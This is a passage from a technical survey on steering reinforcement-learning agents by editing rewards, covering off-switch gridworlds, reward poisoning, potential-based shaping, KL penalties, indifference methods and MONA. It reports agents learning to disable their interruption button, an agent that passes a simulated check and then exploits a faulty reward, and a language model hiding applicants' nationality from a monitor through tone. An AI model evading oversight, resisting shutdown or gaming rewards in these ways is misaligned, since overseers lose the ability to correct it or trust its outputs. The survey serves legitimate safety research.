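| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

The supervisor overrides actions only in reality. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the same policies as they would without a supervisor, so they show no spillover. Empirical Sarsa changes its initial choice to avoid the place where overrides happen. Evolution strategies change the policy in simulation, so the agent passes the check and then exploits the faulty reward in reality. An honest agent would score 1.8. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring Q-learning agent arguably preferable to the deceptive one, because its repeated failures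 show the supervisor that the reward is faulty.

They also used a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), in which an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal. On one square, it has a 50% chance of being held until the episode ends. It can prevent this by taking a longer path over a button that disables the interruption. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to go to the button, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to avoid it. The result for Virtual Sarsa is less certain, because individual runs switched between the two strategies during training.

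The environment, the reward and the interruption were the same for all four algorithms, so to predict the spillover, a designer needs to know how the agent learns as well as the solution to the MDP. Whether an agent ignores overrides depends on which next action its learning rule uses. An earlier explanation was that "off-policy" methods, which can learn about one policy while following another, ignore overrides and "on-policy" methods do not, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores them.

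Other methods give different results. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent learned from a "parent" who chose between clips of its behaviour. In 100 trials, the agent never learned to press the button. The parent would never prefer a clip in which the agent avoided interruption, so the button had in effect become a specified state.

### When the agent should not ignore overrides

Designers should not always use algorithms that ignore overrides, as another gridworld from Leike and colleagues shows. A bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards many of the agent's actions are replaced by random ones, which makes the goal harder to reach. In Langlois and Everitt's version, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it. The two that drank it were the only two that had behaved well with the off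 switch. Q-learning treats the random actions as it treats the operator's, by assuming that it will be free to choose the best action next time.

A designer can sometimes get both cases right by changing what the agent records. If a Q-learning agent records the action it intended instead of the one it executed, stumbling becomes part of the environment, and the agent learns that "forward" often leads sideways after whisky. The designer can record intended actions for the whisky and executed actions for the off switch. But this method works only if the override depends solely on the state and what the policy would do there, so it can't represent the supervisor who checks the agent's policy in simulation before letting it act in reality.

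Overrides can also leave an agent unprepared to act without them. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that in policy-gradient methods, the agent gets no learning signal for its own choice at a step where the supervisor overrides it. The policy can therefore remain unreliable in the states where the supervisor intervenes most often. A common remedy is to also train the agent to imitate the overrides.

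Orseau and Armstrong describe a case in which an agent should plan for an interruption without resisting it. If an operator switches a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should accept this and arrange its work so that the interruption does little harm. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again cannot do that, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

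## Finding the smallest reward change that secures the wanted behaviour

A designer can change the rewards so that the agent's best policy is acceptable, without forbidding or interrupting anything. Many reward functions usually qualify. Choosing the one closest to the original seems natural, though it may not keep the agent's behaviour close to what it was.

Computer scientists first studied this problem as one of paying someone to behave differently. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the example of a child who goes to the park on his way home from school and stays there. His parents can offer rewards in certain places, such as snack money on the way home, but they cannot punish him. If R(s) is the child's own reward in state s and Δ(s) is his parents' payment there, he plans with R + Δ. His parents must keep the expected discounted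 total of the payments within a budget.

Suppose the parents have chosen one complete policy for the child. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008) shows that a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly, finds the smallest payments that secure this policy, using the inequalities that define its reward region. If the parents instead want whichever policy suits them best among those they can secure within their budget, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

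Zhang and Parkes prove this by reducing the knapsack problem to a payment problem. An agent passes a row of items and can take or leave each one. Taking item i costs the agent c_i and is worth v_i to the payer, who must offer c_i to get the agent to take it. Choosing which items to pay for on a limited budget is then the knapsack problem. Their exact method took 4 to 7 minutes on a 20-state model of a walk home, and the time seemed to grow exponentially with the number of states.

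The parents have their own reward function, which gives every state a value. Zhang and Parkes warn that changing an agent's environment "may have unexpected or undesirable consequences", but in their model such a consequence matters only if the parents' reward function includes it.

### Reward poisoning

An attacker who can tamper with an agent's rewards faces almost the same problem. Let R̄ be the original rewards, π† the policy the attacker wants and ρ(π, R) the score of policy π under rewards R. The attacker solves

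minimise ‖R̄ − R‖ over R, subject to ρ(π†, R) ≥ ρ(π, R) + ε for every other policy π.

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures the reward change, ‖R̄ − R‖, as a straight-line distance. The attacker wants this distance to be small to avoid detection. Unlike the parents' budget, the distance includes changes to rewards that the agent never collects.

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) proves that the problem always has a solution when the agent has some chance of visiting every state. The attacker can secure the target policy by changing only the rewards for actions that policy doesn't take. The smallest change is also easy to compute, because every condition is linear and the attacker only has to compare the target with policies that differ from it in one state.

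A full target policy specifies an action for every state, so there can be no spillover. But few designers could choose all those actions for a large problem. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extended policy teaching to targets that cover only part of a policy. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the attacker can accept several actions in a state, or any action at all.

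### Ruling out only certain actions

Banihashem and colleagues turn the attack into a tool for designers who know only what the agent should not do. The designer lists the admissible actions in each state and looks for rewards under which every near-optimal policy is admissible. Among these, the designer chooses the R that minimises

‖R̄ − R‖ − λ ρ(π, R̄),

where π is the near-optimal policy under R that performs worst under the original rewards.

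The first term, the cost, keeps the new reward function close to the original and limits spending where rewards are real payments. The second term helps maintain performance on the original task, because an agent can easily avoid forbidden actions by doing nothing useful. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much performance matters relative to cost. Neither term compares the new policy with the old one.

A policy is admissible if it takes admissible actions in every state it visits. If this requirement also covered unvisited states, the designer's problem would often have no solution, because a near-optimal policy can take any action in those states.

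However, the exemption also lets the designer satisfy a ban by keeping the agent away from the state where it applies. In the example of fast and careful work, suppose that every run starts at S and the designer rules out only "fast" in A. To get careful work, the designer could set the rewards for "fast" and "careful" both to 8, which is a distance of √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 from the original rewards (leaving out the small margin ε). Sending the agent right to B takes a distance of only 0.95. The designer lowers the rewards for going left and for "fast" by about 0.5 and 0.45, and raises the rewards for going right and for B by the same amounts, respectively.

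Under the original rewards, going right is also worth 7.2, compared with 5.4 for careful work. Both terms therefore favour a policy with no careful work. To get careful work, the designer would have to rule out going right as well.

### Why the search is hard

Leaving more of the policy unspecified never increases the smallest reward change needed, because it makes more policies acceptable. If every action is admissible, no change is needed. But when the designer rules out some actions without specifying a full target policy, the smallest change can be very hard to find.

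Suppose a state has three actions, of which only the third is forbidden, and the choice does not affect what happens next. Rewards of 10, 0 and 9 make the first action best, and rewards of 0, 10 and 9 make the second best, so both sets are acceptable. Their average is 5, 5 and 9, which makes the forbidden action best. The acceptable rewards therefore do not form a single region that a linear program could search. Each acceptable policy has its own region of rewards, and ten states with three admissible actions each give 3^10, or 59,049, policies to search. The designer can avoid this search by treating each state alone only in special cases such as bandit problems.

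Banihashem and colleagues prove that even a rough answer is hard to find. Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions, and set λ to zero so that only cost matters. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems in which the smallest change is at most ξ from problems in which it is more than

ξ × √((|S| · |A|)^(1−p)).

With 10,000 pairs of states and actions and p close to 0, the second number is almost 100 times the first.

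The proof uses a known hard problem, in which we are given 3k items and a list of groups of three and must decide whether k of the groups cover every item exactly once. It turns each item into a state in which the agent would take a forbidden action, and each group into a state that the agent can reach from its three item states by admissible actions. Raising the reward in a group's state by 1 makes the admissible action leading to it good enough in all three item states.

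Another state limits how much the designer can raise the group rewards in total. Its forbidden action leads to a random group, so that action becomes attractive if the raises add up to much more than k. If an exact cover exists, the designer can raise k rewards by 1 each, which changes the reward function by a distance of √k. Otherwise, the designer has to change rewards in many duplicate item states, which makes the distance much larger. A method that could reliably find a nearly smallest change would therefore reveal whether an exact cover exists.

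### Bounds and a local search

Since the exact answer is out of reach, Banihashem and colleagues study a closely related problem in which the designer chooses one admissible policy and rewards that force it. They measure a solution by

Φ = reward change + λ × score lost compared with the best unrestricted policy,

with the score always taken under the original rewards. Two bounds apply to the smallest possible Φ:

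(λ + (1 − γ)/2) Δρ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + 1/μ_min) Δρ + e,

(λ μ_min + (1 − γ)/2) ΔQ ≤ Φ ≤ (λ + √|S|) ΔQ + e.

Here Δρ is the difference in score between the best policy and the best admissible one. Each admissible policy has a largest loss in action value among the states it visits, and ΔQ is the smallest of these losses. The number μ_min is the smallest nonzero occupancy that any deterministic policy gives any state, and e = (ε/μ_min)√(|S| · |A|) accounts for the margin.

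A restriction greatly increases the objective being minimised if even the best admissible policy performs much worse than the best policy overall, or if every admissible policy takes a far-from-optimal action in some state. The bounds can be far apart. With λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and μ_min = 0.01, the first pair is 1.05 Δρ and 101 Δρ + e.

Their practical method is a local search:

1. Start with the admissible policy that scores highest under the original rewards, and estimate the smallest reward change that forces it.
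2. List the states it visits, starting with the one where its action loses most compared with the best action.
3. For the first state on the list, rule out the policy's current action there. Find the best remaining policy and estimate the cost of forcing it.
4. If cost minus λ times score has fallen, adopt the new policy, keep the extra ban and return to step 2. Otherwise, try the next state on the list.
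5. When no state gives an improvement, output rewards that force the current policy.

The search always ends because each adopted policy leaves fewer candidates. The result is at least as good as forcing the best admissible policy, although it may not be the best possible. In step 3, the search rules out actions the designer had no objection to, only because another policy might take a smaller reward change to force.

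### Three small worlds

Banihashem and colleagues tried the search in three small navigation problems, with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. When the agent reaches a goal, it collects that goal's reward and returns to the start.

- **Cliff:** the goal gives 20 and every other action −1. Moves onto squares at the cliff edge are inadmissible.
- **Action hacking:** three goals give 50, 10 and 5, and other actions give −1. The move into the goal worth 50 is inadmissible, because an attacker could hijack it later. In the square next to the start, moving right takes the agent up instead 20% of the time.
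- **Grass and mud:** two goals give 50 each. Actions on the four grass squares give 10, actions on the one mud square −2 and all others −1. The designer wants to preserve the grass, so moves onto it are inadmissible.

The table shows cost minus score for each policy the designer might force, so lower is better. The "smallest ΔQ" policy has the smallest worst-case loss in action value. The unrestricted policy breaks the rules and is included only for comparison.

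| World | Best unrestricted | Best admissible | Smallest ΔQ | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.27 | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | −2.04 | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | −9.54 | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff environment, the local search kept the best admissible policy, which takes a longer path to the goal. The "smallest ΔQ" policy is also admissible, but it moved back and forth between the start and the square below it and never reached the goal. In the action-hacking world, the search produced a policy that goes to the goal worth 5, because this required a smaller reward change than going to the goal worth 10.

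In the grass-and-mud world, the agent originally crosses the grass to reach one of the goals. The best admissible policy takes another path to the same goal. The local search instead chose rewards that send the agent to the other goal. The agent earns less there under the original rewards, but steering it there takes a smaller reward change. The table shows the size of the reward change minus the agent's score, so the change must be smaller by 9.46 − 7.92 = 1.54, plus any score the agent loses by switching goals.

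The smaller reward change is enough if the designer cares only about the grass. But suppose that reaching a goal means delivering a parcel, and people are waiting at the first goal. The larger change would have sent the agent around the grass to those people, while the smaller one sends it to a different goal, so they get no deliveries. The designer did not specify which goal to use, and the objective reflects the switch only through the lower score.

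Here, a small change in reward causes a large change in policy, as it can near a tie between actions. A higher λ would favour the original goal because the new one scores lower, but it could not break a tie between two goals with equal scores. This hand-built grid shows that the smallest reward change isn't always the most cautious one, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

### Agents that are still learning

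So far, the agent has solved the new problem as soon as its rewards changed. Zhang and Parkes left learning agents to future work. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, consider several agents that improve their policies step by step, while a mediator adjusts extra payments along the way. Each new policy depends only on the current policy and the current rewards:

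π_(t+1) ~ f(π_t, r + u_t),

where r is the agents' own reward, u_t is the mediator's payment at step t and f is the learning rule. The mediator may not know f, but has a list of candidates. It chooses a payment strategy that maximises, on average over the candidates,

β × goal(π_(T+1)) − total payments over T steps.

The goal function scores the final policy, and β sets its weight relative to the payments. The steering gap is how far that score falls short of the best possible. Huang and colleagues prove that when agents use natural policy gradient, a common learning rule, the mediator can make the gap as small as it likes, given enough steps and large enough payments.

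The main test was the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players each earn 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter earns 0 and the gatherer earns 4. Without payments, many starting policies led both players to gather, although both would have been better off hunting.

In one version, the mediator didn't know whether the agents' average learning rate was 0.7 or 1.0. Payments designed for the faster agents brought the slower ones close enough to the goal in only 13% of runs. Payments designed for the slower agents always worked on the faster ones but cost 8.2 instead of 5.6. A strategy that updated its estimate of the learning rate succeeded in 87% of runs with the slower agents, at a cost of 10.5, and in 99% of runs with the faster ones, at a cost of 6.1.

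The goal function determines what the mediator measures. If the goal is closeness to a complete target policy, a change in any state counts. In the Stag Hunt, the goal was the players' total earnings, so a change that left total earnings the same would not count. The goal also covers only the final policy, so the agents' earlier behaviour matters only through the payments.

The effect may also end when the payments do, depending on whether the target behaviour is stable. Once both players hunt, neither gains by switching alone, so the mediator can stop paying. Without this stability, the mediator has to keep paying, as *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) points out for very large groups of agents.

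*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) tracks behaviour over the whole game with a "directness gap", which measures how far the players' actions depart from the mediator's target. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, add an "optimality gap" for the mediator's own utility. They prove that over T rounds both gaps shrink roughly as T^(−1/4) and average payments as T^(−1/8). Playing 10,000 times as many rounds would cut the bound on the gaps to about a tenth and the bound on payments to about a third. None of these measures would reflect an effect on people outside the game unless the mediator's utility included it.

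### Principals with goals of their own

In related work, the principal, who shapes the agent's rewards, tries to maximise a reward function of her own. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, give an example in which the agent can follow a path worth 8 to him and 2 to the principal, or one worth 7 to him and 3.5 to her. A bonus of 1 for the second path makes the two equally good for the agent, who is then assumed to choose the one she prefers, while a bonus of 0.99 leaves his choice unchanged. Ben-Porat and colleagues count only the principal's reward and the size of the bonuses, so a change in the agent's behaviour matters only if it affects her reward. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), the principal subtracts what she pays from her reward, but her objective again does not favour the agent's old behaviour.

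Preferences about individual steps can also interfere with the task. *IncentRL* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward when an action's likely outcome differs from what the designer prefers. If the designer prefers every step to bring the agent closer to its goal, the penalty can discourage the agent from stepping back to reach a door.

An experiment with language models shows why designers should measure more than the behaviour they want to change. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: a solver, which wrote a program or abstained, and an auditor, which could write a test to expose a bug. A controller repeatedly chose among eight sets of training rewards, based on how much the principal valued each outcome: 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for an error it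 caught, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an error it missed.

On held-out problems, incorrect programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all samples, compared with 60.8% after training with a fixed reward for correctness. On 400 tasks from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the share was 57%, compared with 84% for the fixed reward. But the solver also abstained much more often. It solved fewer of the new tasks than the model trained with the fixed reward, and its overall value to the principal was lower than the original model's.

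A solver can avoid wrong answers by abstaining, without learning to give right ones, much as going to B avoided fast work without producing careful work. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor and rewarded it for abstaining, it abstained almost every time. They ran each training method only once, so the exact figures may differ in a repeat. They noticed the drop in solved tasks on LiveCodeBench because they didn't count only wrong answers, which would have shown just an improvement.

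## Keeping the old policy everywhere else

Even the smallest reward change can send an agent to a different goal, so a designer who wants the rest of the policy to stay the same has to make that an explicit aim. Several methods can help, although researchers devised most of them for other purposes, such as faster learning or safe shutdown.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards for progress so that an agent does not have to find a distant goal by chance. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how this went wrong when Randløv and Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

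Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that cannot cause this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Riding away from the goal now costs the agent what it gained by riding towards it, so circling earns nothing overall.

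To see why the best policy stays the same, subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q and rearrange:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) [F(s, a, s′) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the new rewards, with Q − Φ in place of Q and V − Φ in place of V. The new value of each action is therefore its old value minus Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the action gaps and A*(s) don't change. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

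Suppose the designer gives state A a potential of 5 and every other state 0. Going left from S now earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 immediately, but both actions in A are worth 5 less. "Fast" is then worth 5 and "careful" 1, so going left is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.

For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot steer an agent by itself. It can never make "careful" better than "fast", because it changes both by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If an extra reward F(s, a, s′) does not have this form, then for some transitions and rewards, every policy that is optimal with F added is suboptimal for the original task. In other cases, a change that is not potential-based can leave behaviour the same. For example, cutting the reward for "fast" from 10 to 9 changes no choice at S, A or C. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends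 the result by describing the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

The guarantee can fail if the task ends in a state whose potential isn't zero. In state C, the agent prefers taking 9.05 at once to going to A, which is worth 9. If the final state has a potential of −1, the agent loses 0.9 by finishing immediately but only 0.81 by finishing one step later. Going to A is then worth 8.19 and finishing at once 8.15, so the agent goes to A instead. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives zero as the standard potential for final states and warns that potentials that change during training need care. The proof still works if each move uses the potential of s when the agent leaves it and the potential of s′ when the agent arrives. It fails if a program replays stored moves and updates only the potential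 of s′.

The guarantee also covers only the final, optimal policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, linked shaping to a learner's initial estimates. As Bahrpeyma explains, a Q-learning agent that stores its estimates in a table and receives shaping rewards behaves like one that started with its estimates set to Φ(s) and received none, provided that it chooses actions by comparing their values. Shaping does not reduce an optimal agent's task performance, but it can change an agent's actions in any state while it is learning.

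### Edits that preserve value

The original penalty changed the choice at S by lowering V(A), and the bonus changed the choice at C by raising V(A). The designer can avoid both effects by setting "careful" to 10 and "fast" to 9. The agent then works carefully in A, but V(A) is still 10, so its choices at S and C stay the same.

The same approach works in any MDP, even when the designer edits several states at once. Let V be the old state values and R′ the new rewards, and suppose that in every edited state s,

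the largest value, over all actions a, of R′(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) is equal to V(s).

Then no choice changes in any unedited state:

1. In the edited states, the old values satisfy the new Bellman equation because of this condition.
2. In the other states, they satisfy it because the rewards there are the same as before.
3. When γ is below 1, the Bellman equation has only one solution, so the old values are also the new values.
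4. In an unedited state, Q(s, a) depends only on that state's rewards, the transitions and the values of the next states. None of these has changed, so neither has A*(s).

The condition uses only old values, so the designer can check each edited state separately without solving the new problem, even if the agent can move from one edited state to another. To promote an action b in state s, the designer raises its reward by V(s) − Q(s, b), which makes it as good as the old best action, and then slightly lowers the reward for any other action that ties with it. In A, the designer raises the reward for "careful" by 4 and lowers the reward for "fast" by any amount.

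Keeping the original penalty of 5 on "fast" and giving the agent a reward of 4 for whatever it does in A has the same result. The reward doesn't affect the choice within A, but it restores the value that the penalty removed. Compensation can accompany a ban in the same way. In the woodpecker example, a payment of 80 for newly occupied land would have made up for the fall in its value from 100 to 20, so no owner would have had a reason to cut early. The regulator could have set this payment without knowing the chance of birds arriving, which it would have needed to predict the spillover.

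But the regulator would have needed to know what the timber was worth. If the new value of a single edited state differs from the old one by e, action values elsewhere move by at most γe, all in the same direction. Any other state with an action gap above γe therefore keeps its old action. The bonus of 10.1 for "careful" was off by 0.1, which was enough to change the choice at C, where the gap was 0.05, but not at S, where it was 1.8. If the agent can return to the edited state, a small error in the reward can add up to a much larger e.

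The proof also assumes that no budget links the states. In the health programme, even a value-preserving edit for one mother could raise her Whittle index so much that another mother would lose her call.

Steering can also change how often the agent visits other states. The agent reaches A as often as before, but what happens after A may differ. If careful work ended in a storeroom where the agent always parked in front of the fire exit, the agent would now block the exit on every run. Parking there would no longer be harmless, even though the agent's action in the storeroom hadn't changed.

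Preserving the rest of the policy can also reduce task performance. Measured by the original rewards, a run from S used to earn 9. After the value-preserving edit it earns 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The agent that turned right in response to the penalty earned 7.2, because the spillover moved it to the next-best job. A designer who needs careful work may accept the extra loss of 1.8, but one who only wants to stop fast work might prefer the spillover.

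### Indifference and compensation

Researchers have used the same kind of compensation to stop agents from preparing for a later change in their rewards. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that works first at the door of a concert and then at the bar. At the door, it decides who gets a wristband for adults. It can judge age by appearance, which is right two-thirds of the time, or ask for identification, which lowers its reward by 1. A human checks 1% of the guests, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake found. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

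If only the door rewards counted, the robot would give wristbands to guests who looked old enough. The bar rewards make sense at the bar, but adding them worsens the robot's choices at the door, where it now gives everyone a wristband. This earns it an average of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for judging by appearance.

Their remedy is a single corrective payment when the robot changes jobs:

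C = (the best expected total under the old rewards) − (the robot's expected total under the new rewards).

A guest with a wristband is worth 1 to the robot at the bar and a guest without one is worth nothing, so the correction subtracts 1 only if the guest has a wristband. The robot therefore no longer gains by giving out extra wristbands. Once it is at the bar, the correction has already been applied and cannot affect its choices, so it still serves guests who have wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for the old rewards before the change and for the new rewards after it. As in the value-preserving edit, the later stage is worth the same to the agent as it was under the old rewards. But their method covers a change of the whole reward function at a set time, and the correction can depend on everything that has happened so far.

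The correction also depends on estimates of value. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected total under the new rewards, which would give the agent a small reason to keep the correction.

Compensation for shutting down can also be based on the wrong expected reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which an AI system that shuts down receives the reward it would expect once it has reached the state with the shutdown button. The system may still have a reason to avoid that state, because a route around the button may bring more reward. The paper suggests instead giving the system the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown.

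### Penalties for departing from the old policy

Instead of adjusting the edit, a designer can penalise the agent for behaving differently from before. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the old policy and π the new one, the divergence in state s is

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)), summing over actions,

where π(a|s) is the probability that π gives to a in s. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. At each step, the agent loses β times this amount. The best policy is then

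π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the value of the state is β log Z(s). Q includes future penalties. To check this, call the policy in the formula π*. Any policy π scores β log Z(s) − β KL(π, π*) in state s, which is highest when π equals π*. Entropy regularisation gives the same policy as a KL penalty whose π₀ gives every action the same probability.

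The old policy must have some randomness. If it never chose "careful", the formula would keep that action's probability at zero, and no reward could steer the agent towards it. Suppose the old policy chose "fast" 90% of the time in A and "left" 90% of the time at S. The designer then cuts the reward for "fast" from 10 to 5, as before.

With β = 1, V(A) is log(0.9e⁵ + 0.1e⁶) = 5.16, so going left is worth 4.64 and going right 7.2. This difference multiplies the old odds of 9 to 1 in favour of left by e^(−2.56), which makes them 0.70 to 1, or a probability of 41%. With β = 5, going left is worth 4.60 and the odds fall only to 5.3 to 1, or 84%. The table adds a weaker penalty and shows what a run from S earns under the original rewards.

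| Policy | "Careful" in A | "Left" at S | Original reward per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 10% | 90% | 8.50 |
| β = 5 | 12% | 84% | 8.35 |
| β = 1 | 23% | 41% | 7.60 |
| β = 0.25 | 86% | 0.1% | 7.20 |

A strong penalty reduces both the spillover and the intended change. In every row, the choice at S moves further from the old policy than the choice in A. The formula depends only on differences in value, and the cut makes "careful" better than "fast" by 1 but makes going right better than going left by about 2.5. The designer can't fix this by adjusting β, since the same β applies to both states. Using a small β in A and a large one everywhere else would help, because the policy would then change mainly where the designer wanted it to.

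The penalty works better with a value-preserving edit. With "careful" at 10, "fast" at 9 and β = 0.25, the agent is careful on 86% of its visits to A and still goes left from S more than 99.9% of the time. V(A) drops from 9.97 to 9.46 because the agent incurs a penalty for departing from the old policy in A, but this drop is too small to change the choice at S. The original reward per run falls to 5.91 because the agent now does the careful work that the penalty on "fast" had led it to avoid.

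Training programs often report or limit the average divergence over the states that the agent visits, but this average can stay small even when the policy changes greatly in a rare state. Suppose an agent switches from 99% left to 99% right in a state that accounts for one visit in a thousand. The divergence there is 4.5, but it adds only 0.0045 to the average. If the agent instead moved from 90% left to 85% left in every state, the average would be 0.012, almost three times as much. A cap on the average therefore allows an agent to change completely in a few rare states. A penalty is safer in this respect, because a rare state adds little to either the expected reward or the expected penalty, and the formula for the best policy still applies there.

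Neither a cap nor a penalty has any effect in states that the new policy never reaches. With β = 0.25, the agent visits A on about one run in a thousand, so a learning agent would get little practice at staying close to the old policy there, or at doing what the designer wants. The divergence also compares actions without regard to their consequences, so a changed turn at S counts the same whether it leads to a similar room or to the other side of the city.

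### Shorter planning horizons

An edit in A spills over through V(A) only if the agent counts future rewards. If γ is zero, Q(s, a) is just R(s, a), and an edit in A can't affect any other state. But in the example, neither move from S has an immediate reward, so the agent would then have no reason to prefer either.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore combine a short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent maximises

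immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Suppose the overseer gives 9 for going left from S and 7.2 for going right, which are the old action values. The agent goes left, and continues to do so after the designer cuts the reward for "fast". If the overseer then lowers the approval for going left to match the cut, the agent goes right. The spillover then depends on a person's decision, which the designer can discuss or overrule.

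Farquhar and colleagues focused mainly on agents that exploit a faulty reward over several steps. Their experiments test whether a later reward can distort an earlier choice, but don't compare policies before and after a reward edit. In each experiment, they gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards, and only ordinary reinforcement learning carried later rewards back to earlier steps.

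In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second reward easy to earn. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate, high-quality tests. This held across ten training runs for each method. But the researchers had to tell the model that it was a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, and they suspect that this affected what it learned.

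In the second, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using the rewritten text. In the researchers' invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its decisions became much less accurate. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary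 agent still hid it. The researchers think this happened because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third was a small grid in which the agent had to push a block into a hole in view of a camera. It earned a reward of 1 for each block, and the episode ended when the camera detected a block going in. Agents with long horizons used one block to cover the camera so they could earn the reward for both. An agent that looked only one step ahead and received accurate approval pushed in a single block, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but a range of horizons still gave good results without leading the agent to cheat.

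Longer horizons make an edit's effects less confined. An agent at S that also counts the next reward will respond to the edit in A. An edit just beyond the horizon can also affect the agent indirectly, by changing what it will do a few steps later and therefore the reward it can expect now. Farquhar and colleagues consider this coupling hard to predict but probably more benign than ordinary training.

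Approval can also bring the problem back. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer rather than on how it turns out. Even then, MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected answers.

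MONA prevents the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Almost by definition, MONA achieves less measured reward than ordinary training, so it is most useful when that measure is unreliable. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring first.

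### Changing action probabilities at run time

A designer can also leave the trained agent unchanged and adjust its choices as it acts. Because the agent doesn't learn or plan again, it can't anticipate the adjustment. If the designer made the agent choose "careful" whenever it reached A, it would still go left from S, because its stored value for A would still be 10. It would earn 5.4 under the original rewards, the same as after the value-preserving edit.

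Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested a version of this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based games with labels for harmful choices such as deception and killing. They trained an agent to score points in each of ten games. They also trained classifiers to recognise each kind of harm, and combined the two when the agent played:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a).

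P_agent comes from the agent's action values, and P_classifier favours the actions that seem least harmful. Only P_agent determines the choice of action when α = 0, and only P_classifier does when α = 1. Each adjusted agent was designed to reduce one kind of harm, and the totals below are averages over these agents. An agent that chose at random scores 100 for violations and 100 for power-seeking.

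| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Adjusted, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
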